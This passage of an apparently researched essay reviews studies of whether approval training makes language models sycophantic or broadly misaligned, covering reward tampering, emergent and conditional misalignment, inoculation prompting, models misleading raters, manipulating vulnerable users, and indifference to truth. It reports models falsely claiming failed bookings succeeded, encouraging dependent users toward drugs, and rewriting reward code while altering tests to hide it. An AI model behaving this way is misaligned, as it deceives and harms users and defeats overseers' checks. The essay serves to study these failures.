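A model's score can change even if its reward doesn't. OpenAI reduced HH's flattery by rewriting its instructions, without further training. New models also differ from old ones in their pretraining text, their size and the answers they learned to imitate, among other things, so a comparison like Rozado's can't isolate the influence of user feedback.

Outsiders also can't tell when users' clicks began to influence the models. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested came out in November 2024, before the April update that added the new signal, and it already gave people flattering advice. That version may still have learned from clicks, because OpenAI called the April signal "additional" and, in its first post, described clicks as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

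Comparing companies with different businesses doesn't settle the question either. Seven of the 11 models in that study were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't easily see whether people who do so keep using them. If the wish to keep users were the main cause, one might expect these models to flatter less, yet the researchers found sycophancy widespread in both open-weight and closed models. But an open-weight model may have learned to flatter from paid workers' ratings or by imitating a commercial chatbot, and no one can rule this out without its training data.

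A company with the data could separate the three influences by training three copies of one base policy. It could reward the first based on paid raters' comparisons, the second on users' clicks and the third on whether people came back. If only the copies trained on clicks and return visits became more sycophantic, the cause would be the decision to reward users' reactions. If the copy trained on paid raters' comparisons became just as sycophantic, ignoring the clicks would not be enough. The company could then train a fourth copy on comparisons from new raters, who had better guidelines and time to check facts, and see whether it was less sycophantic.

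## Whether learned flattery spreads, and whether the wording of the task changes that

Even if a company knows exactly whose approval made its model sycophantic, it doesn't know what else the model learned. If the model also began to cheat or deceive in ways that nobody rewarded, the raters' preference for agreement couldn't be the whole explanation. Support for the corruption account is therefore most likely to come from experiments on how far a learned fault spreads.

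### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of artificial tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct. The first rewarded agreement with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a task in which it could rewrite the code that calculated its reward, something it had never had the chance to do in training.

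The model tampered in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered tests in a way that would hide this. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 attempts, although a rate of 0.14% would have produced about 137 cases. When the researchers then trained the model not to flatter, it tampered less often but didn't stop.

This is weaker evidence about flattery than it may seem. Before the final task, the researchers had also rewarded the model for falsifying a checklist, which is much closer to rewriting a reward than agreeing with a user's politics is. The rewards for misconduct also came from the tasks' design, not from human raters. The experiment shows that small faults can lead to a serious one if every step in between is rewarded, though the serious one remains rare even then.

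### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that faults could spread much further after simpler training. They trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. On questions unrelated to code, the models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad conduct produces many other kinds. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after such training, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks.

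Even harmless training examples can make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became misaligned, whereas a model trained on popular tastes did not.

The damage varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict how badly it will answer particular questions afterwards. So the training may partly bring out tendencies the model already had.

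These results show that a model can learn more than its training examples demonstrate, but not that approval corrupts models, because the models were imitating examples and received no reward. Flattery may also spread less than insecure code does. Someone who gives insecure code to a trusting user is probably careless or malicious, but decent people often flatter each other. A model that learns to flatter could therefore become more ingratiating in general without becoming more likely to praise Nazis.

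### Flattery without flattering examples

Training can also produce sycophancy from data that contain none. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced this in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on about 260,000 comparisons between answers. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected one, without anyone judging which was better. When a user objected to a correct answer, OLMo abandoned it 12% of the time before this training and 32% of the time afterwards.

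Few of the comparisons resembled that test. Only 4% contained more than one round of conversation, and the researchers found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. In none of those did a model give in to a false objection. But Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo seems to have learned this difference from their answers about other things. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers counted as the better ones, the rate at which OLMo gave in fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious comparisons made little difference.

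Neither account fits this result well. Sycophancy followed the direction of the training signal, as the exposure account requires, but nobody had asked for it, and a reader would have found nothing wrong with the comparisons. If human raters usually prefer the answers of more capable models, and those models are more sycophantic, the raters' preferences could make a model sycophantic even if they never approved a flattering answer.

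That last step is conjecture, because the preferences came from a fixed rule and an AI judge. The AI judge's comparisons alone also had less than half the effect of the full set. Preference training often adds little sycophancy. Yang and Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that models in three families were already at least 92% as sycophantic before it as after.

### Winning over an audience

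El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to approval training. They had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. Real people also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

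Deception and other harmful content increased in nine of ten cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one version of the training, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while its posts became more popular, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

El and Zou call this emergent misalignment, but they looked for deception in the same kinds of message they had trained the models to write. The exposure account predicts that models will exaggerate a product if doing so wins customers. Evidence for the corruption account would be a model that had learned to sell products and then also began to hide faults in its code.

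### Asking for the fault

Betley and colleagues also prevented most of the spread without changing the answers. They trained other models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Those models did not show broad misalignment on the usual questions.

Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaves the request out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four tasks in *Inoculation Prompting*, which has the same main title as Tan and colleagues' paper from the same month. In each task, a small open model imitated examples that combined a useful skill with a fault. The table describes the more successful instructions.

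| Task and model | Fault in the examples | Request added in training | Result without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (Qwen 2 7B) | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | Less cheating and more correct solutions |
| Restaurant reviews (Llama 3 8B) | Reviews that mention ambiance always score higher | Score those reviews higher | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
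| Greatest common divisors (Gemma 2B) | The model always confirms the user's answer | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| Replies to Reddit posts (Qwen 2 7B) | Persuasive but abusive replies | Write a very mean reply | Less abuse and slightly more persuasion |

On all four tasks, the best requests worked better than training as usual and adding a warning only when the model was in use. Irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", did much worse than requests that described the fault.

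For the arithmetic task, which concerns sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, about 1,000 examples in which a user works out a greatest common divisor and asks whether the answer is right. The user is always right, and the model praises him, confirms his answer and then works through the solution. A model could learn from these examples either to confirm correct answers or to confirm whatever the user says, just as the agent in Langosco's video game could learn either to reach the coin or to run to the right. Ordinary training on the examples made Gemma more willing to confirm wrong answers.

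The researchers repeated the training with an extra sentence in each prompt. Most sentences that said the user's answer was correct, or told the model to behave as if it was, made Gemma less likely to confirm wrong answers when it was later tested without the sentence. The improvement carried over to other kinds of problem. Gemma became slightly worse at finding greatest common divisors itself, but improved on an unfamiliar task. The researchers also tested a model with ordinary training by adding warnings to its prompts that the user might be wrong, but even the best of the seven warnings they tried made little difference.

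One plausible explanation is that the extra sentence removed the need to defer to the user. If the prompt already states that the user is right, a model can confirm his answer by relying on the prompt, so the examples no longer strengthen a habit of deferring to users.

Other wordings, such as requests to praise the user, mostly left Gemma as sycophantic as ordinary training had, or more so. The requests for praise did make it compliment users less often, but it still endorsed their wrong answers, even though praise and agreement had appeared together in every training example.

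Small changes in wording also mattered, which makes the method hard to rely on. Replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" removed much of the benefit. Perhaps "respond" refers only to what the model writes, while "behave" also covers how it treats the claim, but nobody has tested this.

The successful wordings still rule out the simplest exposure account, because Gemma imitated the same answers each time but ended up with different habits. They are compatible with the amended account, in which a model learns what to do given the prompt.

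### What the wording does

Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the effect:

rate afterwards − rate before = k × (rate in the examples − rate the request already produces)

The rates on the left measure how often the model shows the fault without the request. The number k is the share of the change learned with the request that carries over to prompts without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time without a request, that all the training examples show it agreeing, and that k is 0.8. If a request makes the untrained model agree 90% of the time, training can add only 10 points, and the rate without the request rises by 8 points to 28%. If the request produces only 30% agreement, the rate without it rises to 76%.

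The best requests should therefore be those that most reliably produce the fault before training. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly a request produced the fault beforehand and how well it protected against it for restaurant reviews, but only 0.57 for sycophancy. Three requests that made Gemma highly sycophantic before training gave poor protection. On the Python task, the requests reduced Qwen 2's cheating after training even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. The gap between the examples and the request can't explain that reduction, so something else must also contribute.

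Inoculation may work like a bonus in Bénabou and Tirole's theory, which can change a worker's later effort because of what the worker infers from it. An assistant that gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user looks malicious, but one that gives it to a teacher who asked for it looks helpful. On this interpretation, what a model learns from the same training example depends on what the prompt implies about the assistant.

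Tan and colleagues' results give the comparison some support. A request that described the code as insecure reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar request that left out the insecurity did not. In another experiment, they first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to later training on Spanish answers reduced how much Spanish the model used under other prompts. "You are Bob" could have this effect only because of what the model had already learned about Bob.

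But the most effective request in Tan and colleagues' main experiments was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which offers no innocent explanation for bad behaviour. A member of Wichers's project, commenting on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, said the original idea was to make the instructions agree with the behaviour that training reinforced. The commenter now thinks that inoculation works by making the model behave worse than the examples, so that training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour. If so, the method has little to do with permission or trust, and the comparison with human workers is mostly superficial.

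Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing one sentence that excuses the fault without producing it and another that produces the fault without excusing it. The first should protect the model if the message matters, and the second should do so if the gap in the formula matters.

### Faults that come back

A model that behaves well after inoculation may still misbehave in response to certain prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning with automatic checks, two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly every time a particular sentence was in the prompt and almost never without it. This result doesn't show what other wording might bring the cheating back.

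Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for broad misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In their main example, which doesn't involve inoculation, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in mixtures with up to 90% insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python text, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

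Inoculation can leave similar triggers. GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved after training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" request, but it misbehaved again when the researchers described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same description did not make the original model misbehave.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with a request to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, most of the models almost never gave their name as Hitler when the request was absent, but did so nearly every time when it was present, compared with 31% for models trained without the request. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to give their name as Hitler in some cases.

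Training that is closer to commercial practice seems to weaken the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation request, and then tested it on other questions with the same request. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Written reasoning also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate, from 18.4% after training on answers that another model had given without reasoning to 3.1% after training on answers with the reasoning included.

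Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, question what inoculation studies measure. Any fixed phrase in the training prompts, whatever it means, can become a condition for what the model learns. Without that phrase, the model then shows less of everything it learned, including skills the developer wanted. This corresponds to a lower k in the formula and might explain why requests protected Qwen 2 without making it cheat beforehand.

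Riché and Warncke repeated seven published set-ups, and in five of them irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed some of what the model had learned. When they reworded the inoculation request in thousands of ways, the wanted trait often recovered, but usually the unwanted one did too. They still think inoculation works partly by targeting the unwanted trait. They ran each condition only once. Their criticism may apply less to Gemma's sycophancy, which was not among the seven set-ups, because irrelevant instructions had little effect on Gemma.

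### Approval as a repair

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), whose main results Dubiński and colleagues summarise. A model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other ways. Inoculation reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

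The researchers also tried to repair the model with RLHF on conversational prompts. Its misconduct disappeared in conversation, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own. The corruption account predicts this uneven result, where misconduct spreads to both settings but the repair removes it from only one.

However, the model's misbehavior came from learning to cheat on tasks, and training on human approval removed some of it. The result shows that a model can satisfy people who judge its conversation while still misbehaving where they aren't looking, but it doesn't show that approval corrupts models.

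### An experiment on approval itself

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, often deliberately bad ones. The others mainly used automatic rewards or simulated audiences. None tested whether flattery learned from human approval spreads to unrelated misconduct.

Researchers could test this by taking a model that has finished its imitation stage and training several copies on the same political conversations, using comparisons made by real people.

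| What earns a high score | Sentence added to the training prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | None | To see whether flattery spreads |
| Agreement with the user | The user wants encouragement, not an assessment | To see whether the wording limits the spread |
| Agreement with the user | An irrelevant fact | To measure the effect of any fixed phrase |
| Correction of mistakes | None | To see whether approval does harm even when it rewards honesty |
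| Nothing consistent, because the scores are shuffled | None | To measure the effect of training in general |

The researchers would test each copy before and after training on politics, medical facts and software tasks in which it could falsify the tests. If the exposure account is right, the copies that earned approval by agreeing should flatter people more, perhaps about medicine as well as politics, but should not cheat more on software than the copy with shuffled scores. More cheating would support the corruption account, because approval would have caused a fault that no rater had rewarded. Even stronger evidence for that account would be a decline in honesty outside politics in the copy that earned approval by correcting people.

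The tests would have to be large, because if tampering were as rare as in Denison and colleagues' experiment, 300 attempts would reveal no cases about two-thirds of the time. The tests should also include prompts that resemble the training conversations, or the researchers could miss conditional misalignment.

Changing the wording without changing the reward is hard, because a reinforcement-learning model is trained on answers it writes itself. If a sentence in the prompt makes those answers more flattering, they will also earn different scores. The researchers could collect and score answers to the ordinary prompts, then add the sentence only when they update the model. This keeps the rewards the same, but the model would then be learning from answers it gave to a different prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues found stronger triggers under that condition. The experiment would be worth running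 both ways.

The choice of sentence matters too. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general requests worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for imitation. Researchers could also state in each prompt how the answer will be judged, for example by the user's satisfaction or by a fact-checker. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries this in two small experiments, one with subjective criteria.

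Finally, the researchers could reverse the reward and train the flattering copy until it corrected people about politics as often as it had at the start. If the copy had also begun to falsify software tests, they could check whether it still did. If it had stopped, retraining it on politics would have fixed the problem with software tests too. If it continued, the earlier training would have left a fault that retraining on politics did not fix.

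## Misleading raters, manipulating users and disregard for truth

Besides agreeing with people, a model can win unearned approval by arguing so well for a wrong answer that a rater accepts it, or by promising a shopper a feature that the product lacks. What the trainers wanted is often clearer in these cases than with flattery, because many people enjoy praise but hardly anyone wants to be told that a failed booking went through.

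### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs.

For the questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a coding model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, usually with two or three easy tests of their own.

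35 freelancers and 10 students judged the model's answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The table's figures for wrong answers cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All answers misjudged, before | All answers misjudged, after |
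|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

These people were paid more for correct answers, so they wanted to find them. The result therefore exposes what people can check in a few minutes, not what they want. This fits the exposure account, as does Wen and colleagues' finding that models rewarded for actual correctness instead became more accurate, and that their remaining errors misled people far less often.

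The simple corruption account fits less well, because the question-answering model already invented evidence before RLHF. Its arguments then were inconsistent, sometimes defending one answer at the start and the other by the end. RLHF made its false arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more believable.

However, a 2026 conference paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage. Without enough information, a model can mostly only guess, and a reward model that can't check the guess can reward only the argument for it. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran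 the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

This failure to replicate covers only one of the three set-ups, and no people judged the new answers. The critics also blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking they had reproduced, but their further test points to other causes as well. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They count this as the end of reward hacking because they define it as a rising reward with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues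 had claimed only that approval rises while correctness does not, and that could still have been happening.

The original team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges can't read a long passage in the time they have. That is a fair reason to keep the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question saw so little of it. The programming result may be more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a length limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but the critics didn't re-run that training.

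The corrected experiment supports the exposure account more strongly than the original did. Once the passage was available to check, a reward based on people's preferences could favour the truth, and training on it made the model more accurate.

### Users who can be manipulated

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model might learn to use that information. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and trained it further over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, because using real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

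In one scenario, the user asks the model to book a trip and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, a user tells a chatbot therapist that he strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rates the therapist highly for supporting him. Within a few rounds the model encouraged such users. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

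The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The model saw a short description of each user, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the rest as independent. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% while still giving the others appropriate advice. In a further test, it still picked out the vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

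Whether such targeting raises a model's ratings depends on how well it can identify vulnerable users. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement one point higher than good advice, and everyone else rates it one point lower. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating only when a user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating, and to target them the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The researchers supplied such clues by writing different descriptions for the two groups. Real users give weaker signs, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversation might collect enough of them.

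A therapist who encouraged only his most dependent patients to take drugs would be corrupt, however well he treated the others. But the corruption account is a claim about what training does to a model, and its plain version has some support here. The original model was disposed to behave well in nearly every scenario, and training removed that disposition towards the vulnerable users. On the exposure account, the model lost it because these users rewarded encouragement.

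The model's treatment of the other 98% of users is more informative. They rewarded good advice and continued to get it. If approval itself did harm, as crowding out suggests, the advice they got should have become worse too. A supporter of the corruption account could reply that the model now gave them good advice only because they rewarded it. Researchers could test this by seeing how the model treats people whose reactions it cannot predict.

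Harmful behaviour learned in one scenario often appeared in others, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a few separate habits. But all the scenarios rewarded pleasing the user, so that much spread is consistent with the exposure account.

A change in the model's written reasoning is harder for the exposure account to explain. When the researchers let the trained model reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. The model hadn't written any reasoning during training, so nobody had rewarded these justifications. They might indicate a broader change in the model, or the model may have written whatever led naturally to the answer it had learned to give.

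Attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought it had worked. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking scenario, however, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip, which the filter often missed. The exposure account would predict this, because users still gave bad ratings for bad news.

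The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated, and the models are also small by current standards. But the GPT-4o update of April 2025 has since shown a milder version of the problem with feedback from real users. Chandna and colleagues are sceptical about paid raters, but they accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading commercial systems. Their agreement isn't independent support, since Carroll worked on both papers.

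### What a model believes and what it asserts

A model that wrongly tells a user his trip is booked may have lost the ability to recognise an error, or it may recognise the error and not report it. Only the second would be a change in its honesty. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difference in *Machine Bullshit*. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. He distinguished this from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to avoid it.

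They tested a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B, before and after training it for customer satisfaction. A customer wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table that either shows whether the cheapest product has the feature or leaves this unspecified.

| What the assistant's table says about the feature | Assistant claims the product has it, before training | After training |
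|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate what the model believed, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. They then compared these beliefs with its claims:

index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The correlation between p and y is r. Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 about four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, the correlation is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on what he believes. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement and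 denies the other two, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model made claims more often, especially when its belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the index can also rise in a model that still takes account of the truth and only needs less evidence to answer yes. Suppose its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The index is 0.13 if the model answers yes whenever its belief is above 0.5, and 0.48 if the threshold is 0.1, even though its belief determines every answer in both cases. The trained assistant may be partly like this, since it claimed absent features less often than unspecified ones, which excessive optimism would explain better than complete indifference to the truth.

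The belief measure is also indirect, because it records how the model answers a quiz question. That answer is itself behaviour, and a model could learn to treat customers and quizzes differently. Even so, the correct information was in the assistant's table, and the model could still use it when asked in another way. Its tendency to report the truth seems to have declined more than its ability to recognise it.

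Other attempts to find hidden knowledge have been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the one trained with RLHF. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets such a result as a detector failing to transfer from one task to another. The second model may still have had some internal sign of its errors.

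The corruption account predicts that a model's honesty will change while its knowledge stays intact. The exposure account predicts the same if customers reward false promises, and these customers did, because they gave their ratings before finding out whether the product suited them. The ratings didn't come from people, since the trained models were taken from an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, in which Llama 3.1 70B played the customers.

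*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tested delayed ratings. A language model simulated the purchase and its result before the simulated customer chose between assistants. Another 200 participants, all real people, then used an assistant trained with either immediate or delayed ratings. The utility score in the table is 1 for the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product.

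| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Both assistants learned from approval, and people liked them about equally at first. The difference was whether the simulated customers knew the outcome when they gave their approval. This is good evidence for the exposure account, and it shows that a company could improve its model by asking for the same opinion later.

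The researchers also tested whether the effects of training only on shopping spread to unrelated tasks. The model trained with immediate ratings did slightly worse than the original. Its average score for avoiding invented facts fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and its sycophancy score rose from 0.685 to 0.700. With delayed ratings, the first score rose to 0.50 and the second fell to 0.667. The corruption account predicts the kind of spread seen with immediate ratings, but the damage was tiny. The improvement with delayed ratings counts against the idea that training on approval is a poor way to teach honesty even when it rewards the right answers.

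*Machine Bullshit* reports that training also increased what philosophers call paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A test that looked only for false statements would miss this harm. On the same utility scale, an assistant's paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards.

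Models can also become more misleading without further training. Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to serve both a user and a company whose interests conflicted. Unsupported claims rose by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A shop's misleading chatbot may therefore reflect the shop's instructions rather than anything raters rewarded during training.

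### When the biased answer is the better one

The customers and users in these experiments liked the misleading answers when they got them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how training on approval can also strengthen a trait that the raters dislike.

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to respond in two ways to prompts containing the words "can you". About half the time it was meant to give a good answer that included the word "AI", relevant or not. Otherwise it was meant to give a poor answer without the word. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained the model on those rankings. At first 19% of its answers to a general set of prompts mentioned AI, but after training nearly all of them did.

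When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. The rankings didn't include reasons, and most of the higher-ranked answers happened to contain the word. People who ranked the same kind of answers produced a similar pattern. An answer with the word beat one without it in 36% of their comparisons, and the reverse happened in only 1.3%.

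Shapira and colleagues' formula for agreement also explains this result, with "mentions AI" in place of "agrees with the user". Under the formula, a trait becomes more common if answers with it tend to get more reward, even if the trait itself adds none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good answer gets a reward of 1, a poor one gets 0, and mentioning AI lowers the reward by 0.2. If only the good answers mention AI, they still get 0.8 more than the others. At an optimisation strength of 3, the share of answers mentioning AI would then rise from 20% to 73%. If good and poor answers were equally likely to mention it, the share would instead fall from 20% to 12%.

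The experimental results are consistent with this. Selecting the highest-scoring answer did not make the trait more common when answers with and without it were about equally good, but when answers with the trait were only slightly better, selecting the best of 16 raised its share from 11% to 33%. The same method strengthened all nine other traits the researchers tried, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and concern for the model's own survival.

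Using a better reward model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried four public ones that gave higher scores to answers without the word when other things were equal. Selecting answers by these scores still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better.

The simple view that training exposes the trainers' incentives fails here, because the judges wanted good answers, recognised them and chose them. Its supporters can claim instead that a model learns whatever goes along with reward. This is true, but we can infer much less about the trainers from it. It would be wrong, for example, to infer from the finished model that its raters were fond of the word "AI" or of Tesla.

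The simple corruption account explains this no better, because the model had the trait before any approval training, and the training spread it from some answers to nearly all of them. A second experiment fits that account more closely. The researchers took two other models in which the word "AI" had no link to quality and trained them with reward models that had learned from the first model's answers. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These models did pick up a habit that no rater had wanted, but they did so because the comparisons were flawed, not because approval tends to displace good motives.

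Tampering doesn't require the model to have a plan or to recognize that it is in training. The researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. OLMo 3's sycophancy, picked up from a larger model's preferred answers, may be a natural example.

Developers have no good remedy yet. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. Two limited mentions of AI to 59% and 67% of answers, but the model's answers then beat its original ones only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, the answers won more than 90% of the time, but nearly all of them mentioned AI. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually limited mentions of AI, but also lowered the quality of the answers somewhat.

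The researchers try to detect the problem by looking for answers that fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. They report a false positive rate of 56%, which could mean either that 56% of the method's alarms were false or that it raised an alarm in 56% of the cases where there was nothing to find. A developer could instead ask raters to compare answers that differ only in one trait, but she would need to suspect that trait beforehand.
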